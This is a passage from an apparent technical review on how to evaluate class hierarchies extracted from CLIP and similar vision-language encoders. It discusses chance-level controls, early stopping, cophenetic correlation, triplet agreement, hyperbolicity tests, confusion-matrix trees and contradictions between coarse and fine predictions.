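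*Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2026) shows how to run such a control on CLIP, though for a different measure. The researchers keep the encoder's vectors and the shape of the WordNet hierarchy, move groups of leaves elsewhere in it, and recompute the score as before, averaging over five shuffles. The same steps would work for the faithfulness ratio, the path score and the agreement rate.

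The path score needs this control most, since a random answer's score depends on the shape of the tree. In a balanced tree with about a thousand leaves, a random leaf shares on average one of the ten steps to the correct leaf, for a path score of about 10%. In a single long chain, where each node splits off one class, a random leaf scores about 75%, because most steps to the correct leaf continue along the chain and the path to a random leaf shares many of them. The extracted ImageNet trees lie between these two shapes, so 39% could be far better than guessing or no better.

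*Is the Geometry Doing the Work?* (2026) audits vision-language models that use curved (hyperbolic) space, where general concepts are supposed to lie nearer the origin than specific ones. A traversal score measures how often the captions found along a path get closer to the origin. A thousand random orderings scored between 18.7% and 22.8%, so assuming a chance level of 50% would be badly misleading. Data with a strong artificial ordering from specific to general scored 20.5%, which is within the random range, so the score couldn't detect the ordering built into the data.

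Scoring each node separately would also make the path score easier to interpret. Mesabah and colleagues do this by scoring each node only on the pictures that reached it through correct decisions. For German traffic signs, 86.7% of decisions were correct at the root, and 75.3%, 76.3%, 87.0% and 76.8% were correct at the next four levels. Figures like these show where a tree fails and keep the reliability of its nodes separate from the length of its paths.

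### Stopping before the leaf

Because hard traversal so often ends at the wrong leaf, Schwalbe and colleagues let it stop at an inner node. A picture of a coach might then be classified as "vehicle" instead of as the wrong kind of vehicle. The method, which they call uncertainty-aware early stopping, has two parts.

1. Before testing, set a similarity threshold for each inner node. They use the 0.01 quantile of the similarities seen in training, the value that 1% of them fall below.
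2. During the traversal, find the more similar child as usual. If its similarity to the picture is below the node's threshold, stop and return the current node. Otherwise, move to the child and repeat.

This rule detects pictures that are unusually far from both children. It doesn't detect close decisions, although Schwalbe and colleagues' example of when to stop is a picture that could be classed as either a motor vehicle or a boat. A picture that is equally and highly similar to both children passes the test and goes down one of the branches.

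With the invented classes A, B and C, the traversal chooses at the root between the A-B node at 15 degrees and C at 65. Suppose the three classes have equally many pictures, scattered around their vectors with a standard deviation of 10 degrees. About 1% of the pictures are then more than 34 degrees from the nearer child, so the threshold corresponds to 34 degrees. A picture between the two children is at most 25 degrees from one of them, so the rule never stops it. In this example, early stopping therefore catches outliers but misses all the pictures between 40 and 47.5 degrees, which direct prediction assigns to B and the tree sends to C.

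Schwalbe and colleagues evaluate the method using the last correct node, where a traversal that runs all the way to a leaf leaves the correct path. This node is the lowest common ancestor of that leaf and the true class. If a cat ends up as "dog", the last correct node is the one directly above cat and dog. They count the steps between this node and the answer, with and without stopping, and normalize the result; lower values are better.

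| Class vectors | | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | unstopped | 0.060 | 0.198 | 0.199 | 0.227 |
| | stopped | 0.069 | 0.190 | 0.170 | 0.178 |
| Images and text | unstopped | 0.064 | 0.253 | 0.109 | 0.242 |
| | stopped | 0.071 | 0.231 | 0.070 | 0.147 |
| Text | unstopped | 0.090 | 0.176 | 0.049 | 0.104 |
| | stopped | 0.086 | 0.131 | 0.014 | 0.035 |

Stopping reduces the distance on the three larger datasets for every type of class vector and makes almost no difference on CIFAR-10. Schwalbe and colleagues conclude that stopping often returns a suitable broader category instead of a wrong leaf.

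On CUB and ImageNet, the text trees have by far the lowest accuracy, 0.97% and 3.3%, but also the smallest distances, even without stopping. This is a reason to doubt the distance measure, since a distance can be small just because the wrong branch was short. If the traversal goes wrong at the root and enters a branch with a single class, it ends one step from the last correct node, no matter how many more correct decisions it needed to reach the right class.

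The measure also favours stopping early, even at random, when the tree is usually wrong. In a six-step traversal that goes wrong at the second step, the last correct node is one step below the root, and the final leaf is five steps further down. Stopping at a random inner node, the root included, reduces the average distance from 5 steps to 1.8. If all six steps are right, the last correct node is the leaf itself, and random stopping raises the average distance from 0 to 3.5. With these distances, random stopping improves the average once the tree is wrong on more than about 53% of the pictures.

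Hard traversal is wrong on 18% of the pictures in CIFAR-10, 65% in CIFAR-100, 78% in CUB and 82% in ImageNet, so random stopping could produce the same pattern of no gain on the smallest dataset and gains on the other three. This doesn't prove that the thresholds are useless, because the break-even point would be higher if mistakes came later in the path. Stopping the same number of pictures at random nodes and comparing the distances would show whether the thresholds help.

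Schwalbe and colleagues also counted the steps from the answer to the true class in SUMO, a large human-made taxonomy of concepts, and found that stopping had no significant effect on this distance. On ImageNet, the average was 4.4 steps with stopping and 4.0 without. On CIFAR-100 it was 4.3 and 4.2, and on CIFAR-10 it was 1.13 and 1.00.

This measure is biased in the other direction, because it penalizes answers for being general. Suppose a taxonomy puts cat and dog directly below carnivore, and carnivore three steps below animal. For a picture of a cat, the wrong answer "dog" is two steps from the true class, while the correct answer "animal" is four steps away. A stopping rule that replaced every such error with a correct but more general answer would therefore score worse than no rule.

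Both problems arise from using one number for two properties, whether an answer is correct and how specific it is. *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models* (Snæbjarnarson, Du and colleagues, 2025) measures them separately for chatbots that might call a Norway spruce a conifer. Hierarchical precision is the share of the answer's path that is correct, and hierarchical recall is the share of the correct path that the answer covers. If the path to the true class has six steps and the traversal stops after two correct ones, precision is 100% and recall is 33%. Always stopping near the root would give high precision but very low recall, so it wouldn't be mistaken for a good result.

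The threshold also matters. Schwalbe and colleagues use a single quantile, 0.01, which fixes one balance between safe and specific answers. *Hierarchical Selective Classification* (2024) varies the threshold and traces how the error rate changes as answers become more specific, treating an answer at the root as a refusal to classify. Comparing such a curve for early stopping with one for random stopping could show, at every level of detail, whether the encoder's similarities help to decide where to stop.

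## Comparing the tree with the model's own similarities

Hard traversal of the ImageNet text trees finds the right leaf for only 3.3% of pictures, but that figure doesn't show whether the clustering is at fault. Comparing the tree with the class distances it was built from tests the clustering by itself, and requires no test pictures, labels or predictions.

### Cophenetic correlation

A tree implies its own distance for every pair of classes: the height at which the two first meet, or their cophenetic distance. The cophenetic correlation measures how closely these heights follow the original distances. *Cluster Analysis of Educational Data* (2015) gives the formula, which is an ordinary correlation coefficient over all pairs of classes:

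r = Σ(d − d̄)(t − t̄) / √(Σ(d − d̄)² × Σ(t − t̄)²)

Here d is a pair's original distance, t is its height in the tree, and d̄ and t̄ are their averages over all pairs. For the invented classes A, B and C, at 0, 30 and 65 degrees, both averages are 0.297.

| Pair | Original distance | Minus average | Tree distance | Minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.134 | −0.163 | 0.134 | −0.163 |
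| B and C | 0.181 | −0.117 | 0.379 | +0.082 |
| A and C | 0.577 | +0.280 | 0.379 | +0.082 |

The numerator is 0.040 and the denominator 0.069, so the correlation is about 0.58. It is this low because the tree doesn't show that B is much nearer to C than A is. Changing the merge heights wouldn't help, because once A and B have merged, C joins both of them at the same height.

With average linkage, each merge height is the mean of the original distances it replaces. The squared correlation is therefore the share of the variation in the original distances that the tree keeps, which is 34% here, and the correlation can't be negative. With three classes, its minimum is 0.5, which occurs when the middle class is equally close to both others, so 0.58 is nearly the worst possible score.

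A positive correlation is therefore not evidence of a hierarchy. A suitable control would shuffle the distances among the pairs of classes, cluster the shuffled table and compute the correlation again. If the correlation is nearly as high for shuffled tables, the algorithm is fitting noise.

The correlation also ignores scale. Single and complete linkage join C at different heights, but both trees score 0.58, the same as average linkage. The heights can therefore be inaccurate even when the correlation is high.

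One large division between classes can account for most of the correlation. Suppose distances average 0.15 among CIFAR-10's six animal classes and among its four vehicle classes, and 0.40 between an animal and a vehicle, with a standard deviation of 0.03 around each average. A tree that only separates animals from vehicles would then reach a correlation of about 0.97. The correlation would therefore be almost no help in judging whether cat belongs next to dog.

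### Triplet agreement

Triplet agreement is the share of class triplets in which the pair that meets first in the tree is also the closest pair in the original table. It uses only the order of the distances. Each triplet has three possible pairs, so a random binary tree scores one third on average.

A, B and C form a single triplet. Triplet agreement is 100% despite the modest correlation, because the algorithm merges the closest pair, A and B, first. This would happen with any three classes. The measure ignores which of the two remaining distances is larger, so it doesn't capture the information about B and C that the tree loses.

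With four classes, the tree can be wrong. In the earlier example with P, Q, R and S at 0, 19, 37 and 58 degrees, clustering merges Q and R, then adds P, then S.

| Triplet | Closest pair by angle | Pair that meets first in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| P, Q, R | Q and R (18°) | Q and R |
| P, Q, S | P and Q (19°) | P and Q |
| P, R, S | R and S (21°) | P and R |
| Q, R, S | Q and R (18°) | Q and R |

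Triplet agreement is 75%. The failed triplet involves R and S, the two classes that hard traversal confused in that example. This tree's cophenetic correlation is 0.54, only slightly lower than for A, B and C.

Perfect triplet agreement doesn't guarantee correct predictions. The tree for A, B and C still gives a different answer from direct prediction on 12% of evenly spread pictures, because predictions also depend on the node vectors.

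Chance level is a misleadingly low standard for triplets too. CIFAR-10 has 120 triplets, and 96 of them mix animals and vehicles. Suppose the two groups are well separated in the encoder's space. A tree with the right top split then gets all 96 right, and if everything below that split is random, it gets about eight of the other 24. Its accuracy is 87%, far above the one third expected by chance, even though only the top split is informative. Reporting accuracy separately for the triplets within each group would show whether the lower splits are better than random.

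Another weakness is that a triplet with distances of 0.200, 0.201 and 0.202 counts as much as one with an obvious closest pair, although the order of those distances may mean nothing. One could leave out triplets whose two smallest distances differ by less than some margin, and report how many remain.

The same check works for a single node. SigLIP's bird-deer node, for example, has eight relevant triplets, one for each of the other CIFAR-10 classes.

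### Testing for a tree before drawing one

Some tables of distances don't fit any tree well, and you can test for this before clustering. A dendrogram, the tree that clustering produces, can reproduce a table exactly only if the table is ultrametric, meaning that for any three classes, the two largest distances are equal. Merge heights always have this property because the last of the three classes to join meets the other two at the same height. *Ultrametric Cluster Hierarchies* (2025) proves the converse, that any ultrametric table fits a tree in which the distance between two classes is the value at their lowest common ancestor.

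A, B and C fail the test badly, since their two largest distances are 0.577 and 0.181. *A (1+ε)-Approximation for Ultrametric Embedding in Subquadratic Time* (2025) measures this kind of failure using ultrametrics that never shrink a distance, and takes the largest factor by which any distance grows. To make the two largest distances equal here, either A–B or B–C has to grow to 0.577. Stretching B–C is the smaller change, and it multiplies that distance by 3.2. No dendrogram over these classes can have a lower maximum factor without shrinking a distance.

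According to the paper, a polynomial-time algorithm can find the tree with the smallest worst-case stretch, but a version of the problem based on squared errors is NP-hard, so no efficient exact method is known for it. Average linkage is a quick approximation, so a low cophenetic correlation can mean either that no dendrogram fits the distances or only that this one doesn't.

Gromov hyperbolicity is a less strict test because it allows trees with branches of different lengths, where the distance between two leaves is the length of the path between them. Any three points that obey the triangle inequality fit such a tree, so the test uses four at a time. It also requires angles or straight-line distances, because cosine distance breaks the triangle inequality. For example, the cosine distance from A to C is 0.577, but the distances from A to B and from B to C add up to only 0.315.

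*A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) gives a simple form of the calculation for points a, b, c and d:

- s₁ = d(a, b) + d(c, d)
- s₂ = d(a, c) + d(b, d)
- s₃ = d(a, d) + d(b, c)

The hyperbolicity, δ, is half the difference between the largest and second-largest sums. In a tree where one branch separates a and b from c and d, both s₂ and s₃ include that branch's length twice, so they are equal and δ is zero. For a whole set of points, δ is usually the largest value over all groups of four.

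For P, Q, R and S, the angles give sums of 40, 76 and 76 degrees, so δ is zero. The four classes fit a tree perfectly, but that tree is a single line from P to S. The dendrogram of the same classes gets a quarter of its triplets wrong. A low δ therefore doesn't show that an extracted tree is faithful, because clustering produces only dendrograms.

A low δ doesn't establish a hierarchy either. If all classes are equally far apart, the three sums are equal and δ is again zero, although there are no groups to find. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles to one another, so they are almost equally far apart.

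Hasan, Ahmed and Roy (2026), in *Lorentz Framework for Semantic Segmentation*, measured hyperbolicity for text. They wrote or collected a short description of each class in four pixel-labelling datasets and encoded the descriptions with Sentence Transformers, a family of text encoders. Their measure, taken from earlier work on image features, is 2δ divided by the largest distance between any two points, and it ranges from 0 to 1. The average over the four datasets was about 0.3, compared with 0.22 to 0.26 for features from two image-labelling networks.

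Hasan and colleagues call the text embeddings tree-like and the image features strongly hyperbolic, the latter because their hyperbolicity values are much closer to 0 than to 1. *Hyperbolic Image Embeddings* (2019) uses the same argument. This is a weak standard, because the four corners of a square score only 0.59 on this scale even though they don't form a hierarchy. Random vectors with the same number of dimensions would be a better comparison. The value for text embeddings also doesn't carry over to CLIP, whose text encoder was trained with images.

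Values from different papers may not be comparable. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* divides δ by the largest distance without doubling it first, so the same square would score 0.29.

### Published correlations

Published correlations between class distances and human taxonomies don't test whether an extracted tree matches the model's own similarities. In *Hypernym Bias*, Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025) studied whether image classifiers learn broad categories, such as "animal", before narrow ones. At different stages of training on ImageNet, they compared two tables of distances between the thousand classes. One contains the number of steps between each pair of classes in WordNet. The other comes from the network's features, which they first compressed to ten dimensions with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together.

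They measured the distance between two classes in three ways: by comparing individual images, by comparing class averages, and by checking how often images of one class lie close to an image of the other. For ResNet-50, a standard classifier, these distances correlated with WordNet as follows.

| Layer | Individual images | Class averages | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
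| Second block | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Third block | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Before the output | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Output | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

Malashin and colleagues call these figures cophenetic correlations, but neither table comes from a dendrogram. The figures measure plausibility, meaning how well the network's arrangement of classes matches WordNet. A tree extracted from the same features could fit those features well or badly, however closely they match WordNet. In the first row, the same layer scores 0.06 or 0.31 depending on how distance is defined.

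In the top layers, the correlation rose quickly during the first five epochs (passes through the training data), peaked at 0.6 about halfway through training and then declined. Malashin and colleagues link the decline to neural collapse, a final stage of training in which the class averages move towards equal distances from one another. A class tree from a fully collapsed network would mean very little, because the distances would all be equal and the clustering would merge classes in an arbitrary order.

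Chen, Guo and Yu (2023), in *Emergence of Symbols in Neural Networks for Semantic Understanding and Communication*, did use a dendrogram. Their network learned a code of 20 numbers for each CIFAR-100 class, and they clustered the codes by cosine distance. The tree had a correlation of 0.341 with the distances between word vectors for the class names, significantly above chance. This again compares the network with another system. To test whether the tree was faithful to the network, they would have had to correlate it with the distances between the codes.

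No one appears to have published a cophenetic correlation or triplet agreement for a tree extracted from CLIP or a similar encoder. Schwalbe and colleagues compare their trees with direct prediction and human taxonomies, but not with the distances they clustered. Nguyen and colleagues test CLIP's similarities directly, but against WordNet's fixed hierarchy.

The missing figures would take little computation and could help explain the text trees' poor results. If ImageNet text trees fit their own distances about as well as image trees fit theirs, the clustering isn't the cause of the 3.3% accuracy, and the node vectors or the gap between pictures and text become the likelier causes.

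### Dependence on linkage

Even a tree that fits well may be one of several that fit about equally well. Dreveton, Grossglauser and colleagues (2025) warn in *Hierarchical Linkage Clustering Beyond Binary Trees and Ultrametrics* that different linkages can produce drastically different trees from the same data, with no principled way to choose between them.

Four invented classes, W, X, Y and Z, at 0, 20, 41 and 63 degrees, show this. Every linkage merges W and X first. Single linkage then adds Y, because Y is only 21 degrees from X, and adds Z last, so its tree is a chain. Average and complete linkage merge Y with Z instead, because Y is 41 degrees from W, so their tree has two balanced pairs.

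Dreveton and colleagues propose keeping only the groups that the similarities clearly support. They call a group valid if every two of its members are more similar to each other than either is to any class outside the group. After clustering, they delete every inner node that fails this test and attach its children to the next node up.

In the example, the pair W and X passes, but the pair Y and Z fails because Y is closer to X than to Z. The chain's group of W, X and Y also fails, because Y is closer to Z than to W. Pruning therefore reduces both trees to the same one, which has three branches under the root: the W–X pair, Y, and Z. Dreveton and colleagues prove that single, complete and average linkage always give the same tree after this pruning. Ward's method, which Wang and Paschke use for their CLIP trees, has no such guarantee.

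If no group passes, the result is a star, with every class directly under the root. This prevents clustering from imposing a hierarchy on equally distant classes. Noise can still produce groups, because the closest pair in any table passes automatically unless there is a tie. Even random vectors will leave at least one group, so the number of surviving groups also needs to be compared with the number that random vectors produce.

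The test is strict for large groups. Malashin and colleagues count 398 animal classes in ImageNet. Pruning would keep a node containing exactly those classes only if every two animals were more similar to each other than either was to any of the 602 other classes. A single pair, perhaps jellyfish and bulldog, could cause its removal. Pruning would probably remove most of the upper levels of an ImageNet tree, including some divisions that hold for nearly all classes. For such nodes, the share of triplets that agree is more informative than a pass or fail.

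### Dependence on images and leaf classes

Trees built from images also depend on which images go into the class averages. Schwalbe and colleagues argue that averaging makes the tree robust, and report that the largest changes they saw were swaps between nearest and second-nearest siblings. They support this with plots but don't report how often the swaps occurred.

Their argument is stronger for CIFAR-10 than for CUB. The random error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of images. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, while CUB has about 59 images per bird even before some are set aside for testing. If individual images scatter equally in both, the error in a CUB average is at least nine times as large. CUB's classes are also more alike, so smaller errors can change the order of the merges.

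The effect of an error also depends on where it is in the tree. *On Hamming-Lipschitz Type Stability of the Subdominant (Minmax) Ultrametric* (2026) analyses this for single linkage, which in effect connects all the items by a network of shortest links. Lengthening one link can change the tree distance only between items on opposite sides of it. With ten classes, lengthening a link that joins one class to the rest can change at most 9 of the 45 pairwise distances, while lengthening a link between two groups of five can change up to 25.

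One could measure the tree's stability by repeatedly drawing a new random sample of images for each class, rebuilding the tree and counting how often each group reappears. One could also correlate the heights at which each pair of classes merges in two trees. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) uses this form of cophenetic correlation to check whether a clustering of methods for tracing a language model's behaviour to its training data holds across models and tasks.

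Stability shows only that the result is repeatable. If nearly all the deer in a dataset stand in front of trees, every sample will contain the same bias, and a grouping based on the background will reappear every time.

Removing a leaf class can change how the other classes group. With all four of W, X, Y and Z, average linkage pairs Y with Z. Without W, it pairs Y with X, although the distances among X, Y and Z are unchanged. Y joined Z only because X had already merged with W. A statement such as "the encoder groups Y with Z" is therefore incomplete without the list of classes.

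The same applies to tests of whether the distances are tree-like. *Embedding Words in Non-Vector Space with Unsupervised Graph Learning* (2020) measured hyperbolicity separately for clusters of words in a learned graph. Many clusters were tree-like, with values close to zero, but others had much larger values and weren't. An encoder could have a clear hierarchy for animals and none for household objects, and a single value for all of ImageNet wouldn't show the difference.

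Dreveton and colleagues' valid groups are safer in this respect. Removing an outside class can't make a valid group invalid, since there are then fewer outside classes to compare it with. But adding a class can make a group invalid. For example, a new class at 10 degrees, halfway between W and X, would be closer to each of them than they are to each other, so W and X would no longer be a valid group.

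## Class trees built from the model's mistakes, and contradictions between coarse and fine predictions

A model's behaviour, like its vectors, can be used to build a class hierarchy. If a classifier often mistakes cats for dogs but rarely for trucks, its mistakes alone suggest which classes belong together. Researchers developed this idea on ordinary image classifiers.

### From a confusion matrix to a tree

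A confusion matrix counts how often a classifier gives each answer to pictures of each class. In *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017) examined the confusion matrices of publicly available networks trained on ImageNet. They reordered the classes to put similar ones side by side, and found two large blocks along the diagonal, one for natural objects and one for artefacts. These blocks contained more than 98% of the errors, compared with about half if the errors had been spread at random. Each block contained smaller blocks. In AlexNet, an early deep network, the large blocks were visible after one pass through the training data, and subgroups appeared in the second.

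Kang and Lin (2021), in *Computing Class Hierarchies from Classifiers*, turn such a table into a tree. Suppose a classifier gives these answers to 100 pictures of each of four classes (the numbers are invented):

| True class | "cat" | "dog" | "automobile" | "truck" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 88 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| dog | 14 | 86 | 0 | 0 |
| automobile | 0 | 0 | 94 | 6 |
| truck | 0 | 0 | 8 | 92 |

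1. Divide each row by its total, so that classes with many test pictures don't dominate.
2. For each pair of classes, average the two error rates. Cat and dog get (10% + 14%)/2 = 12%, automobile and truck get 7%, cat and truck get 1%, and the other pairs get zero.
3. Merge a pair if its similarity is above zero and within a small margin of the highest similarity that either class has with any other. With the margin set to a tenth of the largest value in the table, or 1.2 points, cat merges with dog and automobile with truck. Cat and truck fail, because cat is far more similar to dog.
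4. Average the similarities between the members of each pair of groups, and repeat. The animals and the vehicles get 0.25%, which is enough to join them at the root.

The link between animals and vehicles is based on two images of cats that the classifier labeled as trucks. The tree would look the same without these two errors, because the algorithm joins any remaining groups under one root.

The method can merge three classes at once if all three pairs pass the test, and if all the similarities in the table are equal, it places every class directly below the root. It therefore avoids some of the arbitrary nesting that binary clustering imposes. A variant lets a class have several parents. For example, Turkish appears twice, once beside Arabic, in a tree built from the errors of a program that guesses people's native language from their spoken English.

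The tree depends on how one uses the table to measure similarity between classes. Some earlier methods compared whole rows. Kang and Lin show that, for a CIFAR-10 network, this gives a tree they find hard to justify, probably because correct answers dominate each row, so the distance between two rows mostly reflects the classifier's accuracy on those classes.

### What errors add, and when there are too few

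Errors reflect how widely pictures scatter around their class vectors, which centroids leave out. Suppose two classes lie 20 degrees apart and their pictures scatter with a standard deviation of 3 degrees. Only about 0.04% of the pictures cross the midpoint and get the wrong label. If two other classes lie 30 degrees apart with a standard deviation of 15 degrees, about 16% of their pictures cross. Clustering the centroids merges the first pair before the second, but in a confusion tree the second pair counts as far more similar.

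Errors also reflect faults in the data. In *Visualizing Classification Structure of Large-Scale Classifiers* (Alsallakh, Yan and colleagues, 2020), a face classifier rarely confused male and female celebrities, and when it did, the picture often contained the celebrity's spouse.

A bigger problem is that accurate models make few errors. The more accurate of Kang and Lin's two CIFAR-10 networks, WideResNet28, is right on 97.61% of the 10,000 test pictures. That leaves 239 errors for 45 pairs of classes, or about five per pair, and a pair expected to have five could easily have three or eight by chance. On ImageNet, a classifier with 75% accuracy would make 12,500 errors on the 50,000 validation pictures. With 499,500 pairs of classes, at least 97% of the pairs would have no errors. A perfect classifier would give a tree with no groups, however well it had organised its classes.

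In *Coarse-to-Fine Curriculum Learning*, Stretcu, Platanios and colleagues (2021) considered using the confusion matrix to group classes for training, but found that it led to a degenerate case. They instead used the similarity between rows of last-layer weights, which they found was mostly consistent across different networks.

Another solution is to use the model's scores on all pictures, not only its mistakes. Alsallakh and colleagues (2020) correlate the scores of each pair of classes across these pictures. A correctly classified picture of a cat still contributes, because it may raise the score for "dog" more than the score for "truck". The calculation doesn't need correct labels, so it also meets Jacovi and Goldberg's condition for tests of faithfulness. For a scene classifier, clustering these correlations separated rooms from outdoor places. The same calculation would work for CLIP,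 using the similarities between pictures and class names as scores.

CLIP's mistakes also follow a hierarchy to some extent. Liang and Davis (2025), in *Making Better Mistakes in CLIP-Based Zero-Shot Classification with Hierarchy-Aware Language Prompts*, measured how far each wrong answer was from the right one by the height of their lowest common ancestor in an ImageNet hierarchy. CLIP made fewer of the most distant mistakes than image classifiers trained on ImageNet from scratch.

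### Asking for the coarse class and the fine class

Even if an encoder's mistakes are between similar fine classes, it may not be able to use the broader categories. A direct test is to classify each picture twice, once among fine classes such as "leopard" and once among coarse classes such as "feline", and check whether the fine class belongs to the coarse one.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Recognition with Vision-Language Models*, provide the figures for such a test on 608 ImageNet classes in 34 coarse groups. They predicted the coarse class in three ways: from its own name, from the mean of its fine classes' text vectors, and by taking the parent of the predicted fine class.

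| Encoder | Fine class | Coarse class, by name | Coarse class, by mean | Coarse class, from fine answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 66.47% | 50.15% | 72.62% | 86.35% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 80.39% | 52.22% | 77.43% | 92.86% |
| UniCL, trained on ImageNet-21K | 30.60% | 53.14% | 59.50% | 66.26% |

CLIP picks the correct class more often from 608 fine classes than from 34 coarse ones. The coarse class containing its fine prediction is correct for 86.35% of images, while the coarse class it predicts directly is correct for 50.15%. The two must therefore differ on at least 36% of images and could differ on as many as 64%. For the much larger OpenCLIP model, they differ on at least 41%.

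More training data doesn't reliably help either. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) measures how often activating a narrow concept also activates its parent. In one comparison, 20 times more training data raised this rate from 8% to 14% at one threshold and left it at 63% at another.

The results look far worse with more levels. *ProTeCt* (Wu, Ho and Vasconcelos, 2023) uses WordNet's hierarchy above the ImageNet classes and counts a picture as correct only if CLIP picks the right leaf and the right child at every node above it. CLIP picks the right leaf for 68.36% of pictures but is right at every level for only 3.32%. About 95% of the pictures with a correct leaf therefore fail somewhere above it. In one example, CLIP labels a tiger correctly but picks "abstraction" over "physical entity" and "marsupial" over "placental mammal".

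This score is harsh because few people caption a photograph "physical entity", and one badly named node near the root can make the test fail for every picture below it. The test also amounts to hard traversal of the WordNet tree with names as node vectors, plus a correct direct prediction, so errors build up with depth. Both problems affect the two-level test less, so it is better evidence of contradiction.

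Some contradictions arise when a model focuses on different parts of a picture for its coarse and fine predictions. *Visually Consistent Hierarchical Image Classification* (2024) shows an example of this, in which CLIP correctly labels a picture "equipment" at the coarse level but labels it "miniskirt" instead of "monitor" at the fine level. If a picture contains several objects, the two labels can be inconsistent even when each describes something in it.

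Newer models still have this problem. *Learning Consistent Taxonomic Classification through Hierarchical Reasoning* (2026) reports that vision-language models often predict the correct leaf class but make errors at intermediate levels of the hierarchy.

### Why "bird" can lie far from the birds

The bird node in an extracted tree is an average of species vectors. To make a coarse prediction, however, the model compares the picture with the vector for the word "bird", which can differ from that average.

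Suppose the vectors for sparrow and eagle point at 0 and 20 degrees, and those for cat and dog at 50 and 70. Clustering these vectors correctly separates the birds from the mammals. But if the word "bird" points at −45 degrees and "mammal" at 55, a picture of an eagle at 20 degrees matches "eagle" perfectly yet is 65 degrees from "bird" and only 35 from "mammal". The encoder therefore labels it "eagle" and "mammal". If the group means, at 10 and 60 degrees, replaced the vectors for "bird" and "mammal", the encoder would label the same picture a bird.

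Xu and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Replacing the coarse name with the mean of the fine names raises CLIP's accuracy from 50% to 73%, so the position of the coarse name explains much of the gap. Taking the parent of the best fine class adds another 14 points, the familiar advantage of the best fine class over the mean.

The mismatch appears even without pictures. Xu and colleagues assigned each fine name to the coarse name with the most similar CLIP text vector, and only 61% of the assignments were correct. Part of the error comes from the categories themselves, since GPT-3, a language model that answered in words, reached only 71%.

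This can be consistent with Nguyen and colleagues' finding that CLIP's text vectors largely follow WordNet. They start from a broad concept and check whether its descendants are closer to it than unrelated concepts are. The invented vectors pass this test perfectly: "bird" is closer to both birds than to either mammal, and "mammal" is closer to both mammals than to either bird. But "eagle" is closer to "mammal" than to "bird", so a hierarchy can seem to hold when the comparison starts from the broad concept but not when it starts from the specific one.

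Nguyen and colleagues also explain when a broad word's vector should end up near its group. In their simplified model of training, a caption can use any name on the path to a picture's class, so a labrador may be captioned "labrador", "dog" or "animal". The word "dog" is therefore paired with pictures of many breeds, and training pulls its vector towards the average of their vectors.

Real captions use broad and specific names less evenly. Xu and colleagues searched LAION-2B, the captions behind several OpenCLIP models, and found that moderately specific names were more common than broad ones. CLIP-style prediction tended to lose more accuracy from using a broad name when the difference in frequency between that name and its leaves was larger, with a correlation of 0.43. The UniCL model in the table, whose training labels included many broad classes, had a much smaller gap between its coarse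 predictions. However, it classified fine classes poorly, which limits how large its gap could be.

Better text vectors can remove many of the contradictions without changing the image vectors. Wu and colleagues kept both of CLIP's encoders fixed and trained only a few vectors that precede each class name in the text input. After ordinary training on 16 pictures per class, the model classified 2.99% of ImageNet pictures correctly at every level. Adding losses for the upper levels raised this to 37.74%, while leaf accuracy fell slightly, from 71.23% to 69.92%. The image vectors therefore already contained much of the information needed for the broader categories.

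### Training each level separately

*Beyond Flat Labels* (Tao, Sastry and colleagues, 2026) traces contradictions between coarse and fine predictions to the contrastive loss. Suppose a batch contains an image of a lion labelled with its species and an image of a wolf labelled "Carnivora", the order that includes both. Ordinary contrastive training treats "Carnivora" as a wrong label for the lion and pushes the lion's image away from it. *CyCLIP* (2022) had already suggested that treating similar things as mismatches might harm CLIP's coarse predictions.

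Tao and colleagues give every picture seven labels, from kingdom to species, and compute a separate loss at each level. Each loss contrasts a label only with others at the same level and counts all pictures that share the label as matches for it. The text-to-image loss gives every label within a level equal weight, however many pictures it has, and the total loss gives every level equal weight.

They fine-tuned BioCLIP, a version of CLIP for plants, animals and other organisms, for 30 epochs. The table shows accuracy on iNat21, a large collection of species photographs, when the model predicts each level independently. RCME, an earlier method, also fine-tunes BioCLIP on the same data.

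| Level | BioCLIP | RCME | Level-restricted training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kingdom | 86.28% | 86.26% | 98.85% |
| Phylum | 56.14% | 83.00% | 98.39% |
| Class | 41.69% | 70.79% | 67.23% |
| Order | 26.95% | 46.46% | 78.22% |
| Family | 30.37% | 44.74% | 78.69% |
| Genus | 47.21% | 59.28% | 68.36% |
| Species | 50.79% | 50.50% | 63.00% |

BioCLIP names the right species on 50.79% of the pictures but the right order on only 26.95%, so on at least 23.8% of them it pairs the right species with the wrong order. Level-restricted training removes this imbalance, but some contradictions remain. The model trained this way is right about the family more often than about the taxonomic class above it, so it pairs the right family with the wrong class on at least 11% of the pictures.

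Tao and colleagues test consistency by hard traversal of the biological taxonomy, from kingdom to species, rather than by counting contradictions directly. Under this test, BioCLIP's species accuracy falls from 50.79% to 4.80%, and the new model's from 63.00% to 33.64%. A version with vectors in hyperbolic space starts lower, at 51.35%, but falls only to 36.89%.

These gains are large, and given the comparison with RCME, extra training on the same data is unlikely to explain all of them. But the published comparisons don't separate the effect of restricting each loss to one level from the effect of weighting the levels and labels equally. The method also needs a full set of taxonomic labels for every picture, which ordinary web captions don't provide.

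### When vectors and errors give different trees

Kang and Lin compare their error trees with Wan and colleagues' weight trees for the same CIFAR-10 networks. For ResNet10, the less accurate network, the weight tree groups frog with airplane and cat, but the error tree pairs frog with bird. For WideResNet28, the weight tree pairs frog with bird, while the error tree separates frog from the other animals.

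Part of the difference may come from the clustering algorithms, which were not the same for the two teams. Running the same algorithm on both tables of similarities would remove this cause. WideResNet28 also made only 239 errors, which is little evidence about any one class. Resampling the test pictures would test whether frog stays apart.

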